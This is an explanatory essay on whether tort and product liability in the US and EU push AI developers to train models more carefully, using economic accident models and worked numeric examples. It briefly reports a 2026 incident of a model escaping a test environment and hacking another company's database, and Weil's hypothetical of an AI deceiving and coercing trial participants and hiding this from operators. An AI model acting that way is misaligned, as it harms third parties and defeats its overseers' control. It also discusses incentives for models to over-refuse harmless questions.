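# Does legal liability make AI developers train their models more carefully?

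## What developers can be made to pay for, and what careful training means

Legal liability is the duty to pay for harm one has caused to someone else. It compensates the injured person and gives anyone who might cause harm a financial reason to avoid it, an effect lawyers and economists call deterrence. Carmakers and drug companies have worked under liability rules for generations. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do too, and since 2024 a growing number of families have sued them over injuries and deaths they blame on chatbots.

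Supporters of AI liability expect it to make developers train their models more carefully. A model is the mathematical function at the core of an AI system that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The developer trains the model, and the deployer, which may be the same company, builds a product or service on it. Safety investment is the money, staff, data, computing power and time that a developer devotes to reducing the harm its model may do. It is hard to establish whether liability raises that investment, because a company that fears a lawsuit can respond in several ways other than training its model differently.

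### How a claim works

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to clear a blocked drain, and it recommends mixing bleach with an acidic cleaner. The mixture gives off chlorine gas, and the user spends a week in hospital with damaged lungs. The user can sue under tort law, which lets an injured person claim money from whoever caused the injury, even without a contract between them. In the most common kind of claim, negligence, the user has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury for which a court can award damages.

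Duty is easy to establish in the chatbot case. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that American law puts everyone under a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people's bodies or property. The duty is much narrower for other losses. If the chatbot had lost the user's savings with a bad investment tip, or caused distress without physical injury, a negligence claim would usually fail at this first step, however careless the developer had been.

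Breach means the developer fell short of due care, the level of care the court requires. Courts look at precedent, expert opinion, safety statutes and what the rest of the industry does. If other developers routinely test their models on questions about household chemicals and this one did not, the omission is strong evidence of breach.

Causation is harder to prove. The chat log links the answer to the injury, but the user must also show that something the developer did wrong led to the answer. Nobody can point to the line of code that produced the advice, because a trained model consists of a vast array of numbers that no person wrote. A jury can understand a missing filter or an ignored test result much more easily than a poor choice of training data two years earlier. Carelessness in training is therefore probably harder to prove in a negligence claim than some other kinds of carelessness.

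If the user wins, damages cover medical bills, lost income and pain, and sometimes include a punitive sum. Most claims end before a judgment. If an injury is worth $200,000 and the user has a 40% chance of winning, the claim is worth $80,000 on average. If a trial would cost the user $30,000 and the developer $50,000, the user can expect to net $50,000 from it and the developer to lose $130,000, so they settle somewhere in between. If the chance of winning is only 20%, the range drops to between $10,000 and $90,000. Rules about proof affect the chance of winning, so they change what a developer expects to pay even in cases that no judge decides. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that settlements also leave few judgments, so courts are slow to spell out what due care means for a new technology.

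### Negligence, strict liability and product liability in the United States

Under negligence, the developer in the drain case pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Product liability, which holds makers and sellers liable for harm from defective products, is strict in name. But for design defects, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm, which is close to asking whether the maker was careless.

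These rules come mostly from state courts and differ from one state to the next. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), concludes that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. Outside product law, strict liability applies to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town. A court could in principle add the development of very powerful models to that list, though a chatbot that gives drain-cleaning advice would fall far short of it. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges rarely extend the list and usually stop applying strict liability once a dangerous object has left its maker's hands.

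It is still unclear whether a model is legally a product. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues found that software was most often not considered a product unless it came inside a physical object. In 2025 a federal trial court in Florida let product claims go ahead against Character Technologies, the maker of a companion chatbot, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 and no higher court reviewed the point. By mid-2026, according to Ramakrishnan, no state court had clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service.

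Whether the drain chatbot is a product or a service mainly affects what the user has to prove. If it is a product, the user can argue from its behaviour, because people are entitled to expect that a household assistant will not tell them to make poison gas. If it is a service, the user has to look for the careless act behind that behaviour, which costs money and lowers the settlement. Ramakrishnan would narrow the gap by letting a jury infer negligence from a clear malfunction alone, but courts have not adopted this for AI models. The proposal also has an advantage over product liability, which depends on a company selling or distributing something. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked into a database of another company, Hugging Face. Nobody had sold that model, so negligence is the natural basis for a claim.

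Legislatures have changed AI developers' liability only slightly. A 2025 California statute bars defendants from arguing that they are not responsible because the AI acted autonomously. Another lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. The AI LEAD Act, still a bill in Congress, would create a federal right to sue AI developers on product-liability principles.

### The European Union

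The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), classifies software as a product and applies to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. Its recitals (the explanatory preamble) explicitly name AI systems, treat their providers as manufacturers, and include software used through the cloud.

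The injured user has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Once the claim looks plausible, the court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes the defect. The court also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the user only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. According to the recitals, the user can benefit from this rule without explaining how the AI system works.

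If a deployer built the drain chatbot on another company's model, the user can generally claim against both, since the directive also covers makers of defective components. Warnings do not remove liability for an otherwise unsafe product, and no contract term can exclude liability towards the injured person. A developer that can still update its software also remains responsible for failing to provide safety updates. It has a defence if it proves that existing scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, which could matter a good deal for models whose behaviour surprises their makers. But according to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm".

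The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data, so the user with the bad investment tip cannot claim under it. It also exempts open-source software developed and supplied non-commercially. The recitals exclude information itself, such as the content of an e-book, and a developer might argue that bad advice about drains is information too. The better reading seems to be that the defect lies in the software that generated the advice, but no court has decided this yet.

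The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* moved the directive's starting date one day earlier. The directive now covers products marketed "after 8 December 2026" instead of "after 9 December 2026", which had left out the 9th itself. Member states still have until 9 December to write the directive into national law. Models already on the market stay under the older rules until an update changes them substantially.

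Many states will miss the deadline. In August 2026, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), by the law firm Reed Smith, counted three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known movement, including Spain and Greece. Germany's parliament has since passed its law, according to a coalition press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November, but *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on 4 December that no government bill had reached parliament. The delay matters because a directive binds governments, and an injured person cannot normally rely on it directly against a company. The national laws will also differ in places; Finland, for example, does not allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect.

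The European Commission has withdrawn a companion proposal, the 2022 AI Liability Directive, which dealt with claims based on fault. It would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and presume causation under certain conditions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it foresaw no agreement among governments, and EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) dates the formal notice to 6 October 2025. The national laws of the 27 member states therefore still govern claims that a developer was careless. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new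 liability act, which one Green member wanted to cover testing and development. The centre-right replied that the AI Act, the EU's general AI regulation, was enough.

### Where a developer can take more or less care

A developer first trains a model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, until it is good at predicting what comes next. This baseline model will continue a text about drains in whatever way resembles its data, whether the advice is good or bad. The developer then shapes the model's behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer trains a separate reward model on human judgments, uses it to score the main model's answers, and adjusts the main model to score higher. Developers can take care before, during and after these steps.

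| Stage | What more care can mean | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and filtering data | Removing dangerous or false material; paying for better sources | Almost nothing, unless the developer describes it |
| Safety training | More and better examples of safe answers; more work on risky requests | Only the effect on the model's answers |
| Testing before release | Searching for harmful answers and dangerous abilities, with time left to fix them | What the developer publishes, and what outside testers with access report |
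| Release decision | Waiting; admitting a few users first; keeping the model's weights (its internal numbers) private | The date and form of release, but the reasons only if the developer gives them |
| Monitoring and later fixes | Watching for misuse and accidents; correcting faults quickly | A change in behaviour, but seldom what caused it |

Applying a safety measure more strictly does not always make training more careful. If a developer filters every mention of chlorine gas out of the training data, the model may be unable to warn users about the gas.

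From day to day, outsiders mostly see the end of the process. Laws in California and New York now require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, which helps somewhat. A lawsuit can reveal the earlier stages, since courts can order a company to hand over its test results and internal messages. But that gives developers a reason not to look for risks, or not to write down what they find, which Ramakrishnan regards as one of the most serious problems with relying on liability. A pre-release test in which the model recommended bleach and acid would be excellent evidence that the injury was foreseeable. A developer that never ran the test has no such record, although it risks a finding that a reasonable company would have run it.

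### Four responses to the threat of a claim

After the drain accident, the developer could train the model to recognise dangerous mixtures and warn against them. Training here includes fine-tuning an existing model as well as building a new one. Deployers who build on the new version also get the improvement.

The developer could instead leave the model alone and change the product around it. It could use a filter to intercept questions about household chemicals, or add a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. This may protect the chatbot's own users just as well, but it doesn't benefit a different company that builds on the same model.

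The developer could also delay the product or withdraw it. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos model from public release because of its hacking abilities. Ramakrishnan suggests that exposure to tort liability may be part of why the industry takes such risks seriously. A developer may use a delay for further safety training, or it may release the same model later.

Finally, the developer could spend the money on its legal defence. It could write contracts that pass the cost to deployers, keep records with a future trial in mind, or lobby against new liability laws, as several developers did over California's SB 1047 in 2024. Reed Smith's five priorities for companies facing the new European rules are to map their exposure, prepare for disclosure, review contracts, audit their security and update practices, and reassess their insurance. Only the audit deals directly with the product.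 This is weak evidence of what engineers will do, since law firms give legal advice, but it shows how much a company can do about liability without changing a model.

A change in how a model was trained is the only direct evidence that liability makes developers train more carefully. Someone who repeats the drain question after the accident and gets a safe answer cannot tell whether the developer retrained the model or added a separate filter. A fall in injuries could also result from either change, or from fewer people using the product.

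## The economic theory of how liability affects care

Economists usually analyse liability by asking whether a company will pay for a precaution that makes an accident less likely, given who must legally bear the loss if the accident happens anyway. For an AI developer, the precaution could be another month of safety training, a filter in front of the model or a later release date. The theory therefore mostly predicts how much care a developer takes rather than which of these precautions it chooses. However, one result, about care that courts cannot see, applies directly to training.

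### The accident model

Angelova, Armantier and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Performance of Liability Rules*, set out a simple version, which they adapted from the work of the Harvard legal economist Steven Shavell and then tested on volunteers in a laboratory. A precaution costs *c* and lowers the probability of an accident from *p*₀ to *p*₁. The accident does harm *h* to people who have no dealings with the company and could not have prevented it. For society as a whole, the precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the harm it prevents on average:

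*c* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁)*h*

Suppose a developer can spend $50 million on testing a new model and fixing the problems it finds, and that this cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident from 2% to 1%. The expected harm falls from $200 million to $100 million. That reduction is twice the cost, so the developer ought to test.

Without liability, it has no financial reason to. It would bear the cost of testing and none of the harm.

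Under strict liability, the developer pays for the accident whether or not it tested, up to its total assets, *w*. Testing makes the payment less likely, which saves the developer (*p*₀ − *p*₁) times the smaller of *h* and *w* on average. It therefore tests if its assets are at least *c*/(*p*₀ − *p*₁), or $5 billion.

Suppose a court applying a negligence rule treats testing as due care. A developer that skips the test faces a 2% chance of having to pay damages, while one that tests owes no damages even if the accident happens. Testing therefore removes all of the developer's expected liability instead of half of it, so the developer tests if its assets are at least *c*/*p*₀, or $2.5 billion.

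| Developer's assets | What testing saves under strict liability | What testing saves under negligence | Does the developer spend $50 million on testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million | $20 million | Under neither rule |
| $3 billion | $30 million | $60 million | Under negligence only |
| $6 billion | $60 million | $120 million | Under both rules |
| $10 billion or more | $100 million | $200 million | Under both rules |

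A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full for the harm it causes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, observed that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. Likewise, a developer with $3 billion would treat a $10 billion accident as a $3 billion one.

Spending on safety is seldom all or nothing, and Shavell let care vary continuously. In this model, a company keeps spending until another dollar would save less than a dollar of expected liability. Under strict liability, a company with very few assets takes no care, and above that range, care rises with assets. Under negligence, a company behaves the same way until its assets reach a certain level, still below the possible harm, and then it jumps to due care.

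The advantage of negligence here depends on the assumption that spending on care does not reduce the money victims could collect. If it does, precautions become a little cheaper under strict liability, because a company that goes bankrupt after an accident would have lost that money anyway. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* concludes that strict liability can then produce more care than negligence. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, also found that negligence can be worse for society than strict liability, better, or no different, depending on the case. In the testing example, the correction lowers the strict-liability threshold only from $5 billion to $4.95 billion, because the developer that tests has just a 1% chance of the accident.

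### How much a leading developer can lose

The largest AI developers probably clear both thresholds easily. Ramakrishnan writes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and their cloud-computing partners are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the next generation of systems. A company that can raise its share of that sum can presumably pay a $5 billion court judgment, although spending is not the same as wealth.

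Neither revenue nor valuation measures exactly how much a judgment could take from a developer. Revenue spent on chips and electricity is not available to victims. Valuation comes closer, because the owners would lose their whole stake if a judgment bankrupted the company. But valuations depend on expected profits, and a disaster involving the company's model could destroy much of that value before any case reached court. The owners would lose that part with or without liability, so liability adds to their incentive to take care only by threatening the value that would remain.

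Suppose the developer would still have $100 billion to pay damages after an accident. It would buy the $50 million test even if the accident could cost $1 trillion, because the $5 billion threshold doesn't depend on the size of the harm. But it would spend too little on more expensive precautions. If delaying a release by six months cut the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 2% to 1%, the delay would be worth up to $10 billion to society. The developer would give up at most $1 billion for it under strict liability. Under negligence it would give up at most $2 billion, and only if courts counted the delay as part of due care. For the richest developers, then, the judgment-proof problem mainly weakens the incentive to take expensive measures against the very worst outcomes.

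A start-up that fine-tunes someone else's open model may be unable to pay for even one serious injury. Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022) warn in *The Law and Economics of AI Liability* that start-ups using AI may go bankrupt and leave part of the loss with the victim or with other companies. A large company could also put its riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets. Compulsory insurance is a common answer to these problems, but it works well only if insurers can tell careful companies from careless ones.

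### When victims go unpaid

A rich developer can still avoid paying for harm it causes. Victims may not know that an AI model contributed to their injury, or may be unable to prove it. Many harms are also too small to justify a lawsuit. Shavell's survey *Liability for Accidents* (2005) gives an example in which a victim suffers $100 of harm but would have to spend $200 to sue. The victim doesn't sue, and the injurer, expecting no claim, doesn't spend the $1 that would have almost eliminated the risk.

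Suppose only 30% of harms lead to payment, and the developer has ample assets. Under strict liability, the $50 million test now saves the developer only 30% of $100 million, or $30 million, so it skips the test. Under negligence, skipping the test exposes it to an expected bill of 30% of $200 million, or $60 million, which it can avoid by spending $50 million on the test. In this example, strict liability no longer gives the developer a reason to test once fewer than half of all harms lead to payment, while negligence does so until the share drops below a quarter.

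The usual solution is to raise damages in the cases that succeed. If a company pays for only a share *q* of the harm it causes, Shavell would multiply damages by 1/*q*. Here the developer would owe about $33 billion for a $10 billion accident, and testing would again save it $100 million on average. In the United States, damages above the victim's loss are called punitive damages. Shavell considers them generally harmful because they can make companies too cautious, but he recommends them where injurers often escape liability, as when a firm dumps toxic waste at night.

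Raising the award also brings back the judgment-proof problem. A developer with less than about $17 billion would still skip the test, because it could not pay enough of the larger award for the threat of liability to change its decision.

Rules about causation can leave developers paying for none of the harm their models cause. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it more likely than not caused the harm. If the faulty code behind a blackout is equally likely to have come from any of four developers' models, each developer is 25% likely to be responsible, so none pays. Some courts have instead made each company pay in proportion to the likelihood that it caused the harm. In Shavell's analysis, this restores the incentive to take care, provided courts estimate the likelihoods correctly.

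### What courts can see

Negligence has looked more reliable than strict liability so far only because the example assumed that courts can tell careful developers from careless ones. If juries found against 30% of defendants whether or not they had been careful, testing would not protect a developer in court. Negligence would then work like strict liability enforced 30% of the time, and the developer would skip the test.

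Real courts will probably do better than that but still make mistakes. Shavell distinguishes mistakes that companies can predict from those they cannot. If a developer knows that courts will require too little care, it takes only that much. This is a danger with AI because courts look partly at what the rest of the industry does, and the whole industry may be testing too little. If courts require somewhat too much care, the developer complies because that is still cheaper than being liable. If they require far too much, it doesn't comply and accepts the risk of paying damages.

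Unpredictable mistakes by courts tend to make companies overcautious, at least if the mistakes are fairly small. Suppose a developer that has tested properly still has a 20% chance of losing in court after an accident. If the chance of a $10 billion accident is 1%, this legal risk costs the developer $20 million on average. It would pay $15 million for better records and more expert reports if these made its care obvious to any jury, even if they made the model no safer.

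Under strict liability, courts need to establish the harm and its cause, but not how much care the developer took or how much would have been best. Buiten and colleagues note that the best level of precaution for an AI system may be hard to determine, partly because making the system safer may mean making it less sophisticated. They therefore prefer strict liability for rare failures that would hurt many people at once.

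The choice between negligence and strict liability matters especially for training. Under negligence, care that a court can't observe doesn't help a developer's defense. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror, which no one can establish after a crash. Much of the work of choosing and cleaning training data is similarly hard to establish. A developer worried about negligence claims would do better to spend on things it can show a jury, such as a test report or a filter. Strict liability gives developers a reason to do the hidden work too, because they pay less when there are fewer accidents. The theory therefore implies that strict liability should encourage careful training more than negligence does, as long as victims are paid often enough.

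### How many risky models to release

A developer also decides how many models to build and release, and for what uses. Economists call this its activity level. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) compared how well the two rules encourage people to reduce accident losses, and found that only strict liability restrains the activity level properly.

In the testing example, each release still carries a 1% chance of a $10 billion accident after testing, an expected harm of $100 million. Under strict liability, the developer bears both this expected harm and the $50 million cost of testing, so it releases the model only if it expects to earn more than $150 million. Under negligence, a developer that tests has met the standard of care and isn't liable for the accident, so it releases the model if it expects to earn more than $50 million. A model that would earn $90 million would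 therefore be released under negligence, even though its expected cost to society is $150 million.

Courts rarely ask whether an activity was reasonable at all, though in theory they could ask this about releasing the model. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Gabriel Weil (2025) gives the example of a driver who hits a pedestrian with an SUV. A court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to others or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to treat AI companies the same way, checking that a company used well-established safety techniques but not asking whether it should have built such a capable system.

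Restraint can go too far if a model benefits people who do not pay for it. Suppose the $90 million model would also bring $80 million in benefits to others, perhaps because other companies learn from it or patients get earlier diagnoses. It is then worth $170 million to society, more than its full cost of $150 million, but strict liability still keeps it off the market. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, would solve this by combining strict liability with subsidies. He also objects to the American practice of reserving strict liability for dangerous activities that are uncommon. That restriction may soon matter for AI. Ramakrishnan expects many more companies to become able to build highly dangerous models, and as the activity becomes more common, strict liability will be harder to apply to it under the present rule.

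### Safety research that rivals can use

Neither strict liability nor negligence gives developers enough reason to pay for research that also helps their competitors. Suppose a new training method would cost $200 million to develop and would then reduce expected harm by $60 million at each of five developers. The total reduction would be $300 million, so the research is worth doing. But under strict liability, the developer that pays for it saves only its own $60 million. Under negligence, that developer may save nothing if courts expect only established methods. It could end up worse off, since a court might expect it to use the new method once the research is done.

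The developer could keep the method secret or sell licences. Secrecy would leave the other four companies' models as dangerous as before, and licences help only if rivals agree to pay. Weil (2024) accepts in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability does not solve this problem. He suggests prizes, subsidies and direct government investment in safety research.

### Weil's proposal

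Weil argues that liability should be the main way to govern advanced AI. He was replying to van der Merwe and colleagues, who had given tort law a smaller role. He starts from harm to third parties. A chatbot's maker has some reason to be careful because dissatisfied users can switch to another one, but bystanders can't put that pressure on it. Regulators know less about frontier models than the companies do, and nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe. Weil therefore prefers a rule that makes developers look for new precautions. He thinks negligence only makes them follow known ones, whereas a company that must pay for every accident has a reason to keep looking even after it has met all the accepted standards.

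Strict liability alone can't make developers pay for harms too large for anyone to compensate. Weil would make them pay for part of the risk of such harms in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have gone much worse. In his example, a company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system has trouble finding participants, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from its operators. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying such a system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk was $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation for their own harm.

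Such punitive damages resemble a tax on risk. Shavell points out that a company too poor to pay for a disaster may be able to pay a tax equal to the expected harm, which is much smaller. Weil thinks an AI risk tax would be impractical because outsiders can't easily tell how much a particular developer's actions add to the danger. After an accident, he argues, a jury at least knows how one particular system failed. The jury would still have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and lowering that estimate from 0.2% to 0.02% would cut the punitive damages from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil accepts that this is a formidable problem but replies that any policy against catastrophic risk needs such an estimate, even if nobody writes it down.

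His example also leaves out how often a near miss occurs. An award of $2 billion matches the risk only if every such deployment leads to a lawsuit. If one in ten does, the developer expects to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. By Shavell's rule for unpaid harms, the award should then be ten times larger, or $20 billion, which could itself be too large to collect.

Weil concedes that the scheme works badly if developers do not expect near misses. In a comment below *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his law review article, he acknowledges that companies might train away the small, visible failures and do little about the large ones. He would limit punitive damages to cases where the best precautions against the small harm also reduce the risk of catastrophe. A court would then have to judge which training methods protect against both the small harm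 and the catastrophe.

Current law is a further obstacle. Punitive damages in the United States generally require malice or recklessness, and courts dislike awards many times larger than the actual loss. In Weil's example, the punitive damages are 200 times the loss. He also knows of no precedent for basing punitive damages on harm that did not happen. He thinks state courts have the power to change these rules but considers legislation more likely. Legislation would also give companies notice before the first accident.

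### Objections from Ramakrishnan and Ball

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that developers capture only part of the good their models do. For example, a model might answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If its developer had to pay whenever someone used an answer for self-harm, the developer would have good reason to train the model to "clam up", even though most people ask for innocent reasons. This counts as more care in the accident model, even though it makes the product worse for a parent with a feverish child. A developer might also leave the consumer market and sell to businesses, where it would meet fewer vulnerable users.

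Like Shavell, Weil would reward such benefits with subsidies. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the model's answers about medicines, because the developer would receive the money either way. The government would have to pay for useful answers to particular kinds of question, which seems hopelessly complicated. This reply is strong where the same answer helps many people and harms a few. It is much weaker for a clear malfunction, such as a chatbot that encourages suicide, because nobody loses anything valuable when a developer trains that behaviour away. Ramakrishnan's proposal to infer negligence from a clear malfunction would also bring negligence closer to strict liability in such cases.

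Weil's supporters might respond by limiting strict liability to especially dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could decide which abilities qualify. A model that can attack critical infrastructure by itself surely would, but one that finds weaknesses in computer code is a harder case because it helps both attackers and defenders. To decide whether releasing such a model was justified, courts would have to weigh its risks against its benefits, as they already do under negligence.

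He also sees some merit in the argument that negligence cases reveal more information than strict liability cases. To prove carelessness, the injured person's lawyers have to investigate a company's tests and internal debates, which they have less reason to do under strict liability. What they find can hurt the company's reputation, and he cites research suggesting that this harm can deter companies more than the damages themselves.

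The accident model also assumes that the developer knows *p*₀ and *p*₁. An AI developer has to investigate to learn them, so Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages investigation applies here too. Strict liability should reduce this problem for ordinary damages, because the company pays whether or not it knew of the danger, but Weil's punitive damages could bring the problem back. An internal memo that put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2% would be a claimant's best evidence for a $2 billion award, so a cautious lawyer might advise against writing it.

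In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, the policy writer Dean Ball doubts that liability does much to prevent catastrophes. Ball argues that the possible losses are so extreme that managers tend to put them out of their minds instead of investing in prevention. If so, the threat of a larger judgment would change little. Weil's proposal partly avoids this objection because it attaches the payment to smaller and more frequent accidents, which managers find easier to imagine. But it works only if those accidents happen, or at least seem likely.

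Ball also compares tort cases to a casino in which only the luckiest win large sums. This is a serious objection to how tort law compensates victims, but it matters less for deterrence, because a large company that expects many claims cares about their average cost. In Shavell's model, damages can differ from each victim's loss as long as they are right on average. The objection becomes serious for deterrence if luck also decides which companies lose, because taking care then no longer protects them.

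For everyday harms, Ball would let developers and their business customers divide the risk by contract, perhaps with AI systems negotiating the terms, and would shield participating developers from lawsuits. A developer could offer a florist generous protection and a hospital much less. A developer that had promised to cover its customers' losses would still have a reason to train its model carefully. Bystanders would depend on whatever protections the two companies, or lawmakers, wrote into the contract. Ball does not expect such contracts to handle catastrophes, and instead suggests narrow technical standards, with protection from liability for companies that meet them.

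## Models of liability between AI developers, deployers and users

In the basic accident model, the company that takes the precaution also pays for the accident. With AI, these are often different companies. A travel agency might run its customer-service chatbot on a model that a large developer trained. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the customer will probably blame the agency. The agency can make its own chatbot safer, but only the developer can change the model that other deployers receive.

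A claim against the agency can still affect how the developer trains its model, because the agency should be willing to pay more for a model that causes fewer claims. How well this works depends mainly on what the agency knows about the model's safety and how much safety work the agency could do itself.

### How a deployer's accident costs reach the developer

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that sells access to its AI model to several competing deployers. The developer first collects safety-training data and trains the AI model on it. Each deployer then bargains with the developer over an access fee, collects more data to train the AI model further, and decides how much to sell. In the paper's main analysis, only the deployers face penalties or lose reputation when accidents happen.

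Safety investment here means the amount of safety-training data. Accidents become rarer as the data grows, following a scaling law, a regular pattern in which errors shrink as a power of the amount of data. A deployer's cost per unit sold is

*a* + *b*/*N*ᵝ

*N* is the effective amount of safety data behind the deployer's version of the model, and β measures how quickly more data helps. *b* measures the cost of accidents that more data could prevent. *a* covers the cost of production and of accidents that would remain however much data the companies collected. A deployer's own examples count in full towards *N*. The developer's examples count for less because they are less relevant to any one deployer, but they help every deployer.

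Suppose there are 40 travel agencies and β is 1, so doubling *N* halves the preventable accidents. The developer's first 100,000 examples help each agency as much as 10,000 of its own, and 400,000 help as much as 20,000. An example costs the same whoever collects it. If each agency wants the equivalent of 20,000 of its own examples and the developer has supplied the equivalent of 10,000, each agency collects the other 10,000.

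The developer collects data because agencies will pay a higher fee if they have less to collect themselves. But bargaining gives the developer only part of what the agencies save. If it receives half, Tsoy's formulas imply that it collects about 100,000 examples. The companies would be better off overall if the developer collected 400,000 examples and the agencies collected none, since the total would fall from 500,000 to 400,000. The agencies would be willing to share the cost, but each negotiates its fee separately and has no reason to pay for the others' benefit.

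In this example, the developer's underinvestment wastes money but doesn't make the chatbots less safe, because the agencies make up for it with their own safety training. When the agencies do no safety training, the developer's underinvestment can reduce safety.

Larger fines or damages raise *b*. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to the 40 agencies, starting from a low penalty.

| Accident penalty | Developer's examples | Each agency's own examples | Preventable accidents, compared with the first row |
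|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 40,000 | 0 | 100% |
| 4× | 100,000 | 0 | 63% |
| 16× | 100,000 | 10,000 | 31% |
| 64× | 100,000 | 30,000 | 16% |

The higher penalty always makes the chatbots safer, but it stops affecting the developer's own training once the agencies start to train the model themselves. After that, more examples from the developer only save the agencies from collecting data, and the cost of collecting data doesn't depend on the penalty. The agencies do all the extra work that cuts accidents from 63% to 16%, but a regulator who saw the drop might credit the developer.

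The developer's limit depends on how easily deployers can replace its work. If the agencies' own data cost twice as much, the limit in this example would be four times as high. A florist who can write a system prompt but can't fine-tune a model has to rely on the developer, so a penalty on florists should affect the developer's training more than a penalty on large software companies would.

Tsoy also finds that deployers generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals, which respond by investing more in safety too. This does not show that deployers are too careful, because industry profit leaves out any harm to customers that the companies don't pay for.

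### When the developer is liable too

An appendix to Tsoy's paper models the case where the developer is also liable. The result depends on whether the law moves existing liability or creates new liability.

If a regulator only moves liability from deployers to the developer, the access fee rises, but safety investment and profits stay the same. For example, if an agency using the model expects $100,000 of claims a year and the law shifts $60,000 of them to the developer, the developer charges the agency $60,000 more. A safer model now reduces the claims the developer pays, but the agency will also pay less extra for a safer model because it bears less of the risk. These two effects cancel out, so the developer's incentive to invest in safety doesn't change.

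New liability for accident costs that training can prevent gives companies a reason to collect more safety data. But new liability for costs that no training can prevent makes each sale less profitable, so companies sell less and gain less from making the product safer.

The amount of safety data depends on *b* multiplied by a margin, the highest price any customer would pay minus the basic cost of serving that customer. If the margin is $50 and *b* is $1, multiplying them gives 50. New liability that adds 50 cents to *b* and $2 of unpreventable cost reduces the margin to $48 but raises the result to 72. With β equal to 1, the total safety data behind each agency's chatbot then increases by 20%. If the liability adds only 2 cents to *b* and the same $2 of unpreventable cost, the data decreases by about 1%.

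In this model, the negative effect on investment has to be small. Tsoy assumes that the AI saves deployers only a modest amount compared with their margin. If unpreventable liability used up that saving, they would stop using the AI. Heavy liability is therefore more likely to keep a product off the market than to make its developer noticeably less careful.

The appendix covers only fees that rise with use, and in its model the two companies bargain over both the fee and the deployer's safety work. A liable developer could therefore require deployers to do more fine-tuning. Under the earlier formulas, the developer would not change its own training wherever deployers already do some of the safety work.

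The companies can pass liability along so easily only if deployers know how much safety work the developer has done and can pay for the harm themselves. If a small deployer is judgment-proof, making the developer liable lets victims collect money they otherwise wouldn't, so it does more than move a cost between two companies.

### Why a weak standard for deployers might backfire

Regulators could instead require a minimum level of safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that a weak requirement on deployers alone can make the final product less safe.

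In the simplest version of the model, safety is a single number. The developer brings the technology to some level of safety, and one deployer raises it further. Revenue is proportional to the final level, and the cost of each company's contribution grows with its square. The companies agree how to divide the revenue before either invests. If they split it equally and the other quantities in the model are set to 1, the developer contributes 0.25 and the deployer adds 0.25, for a final level of 0.50.

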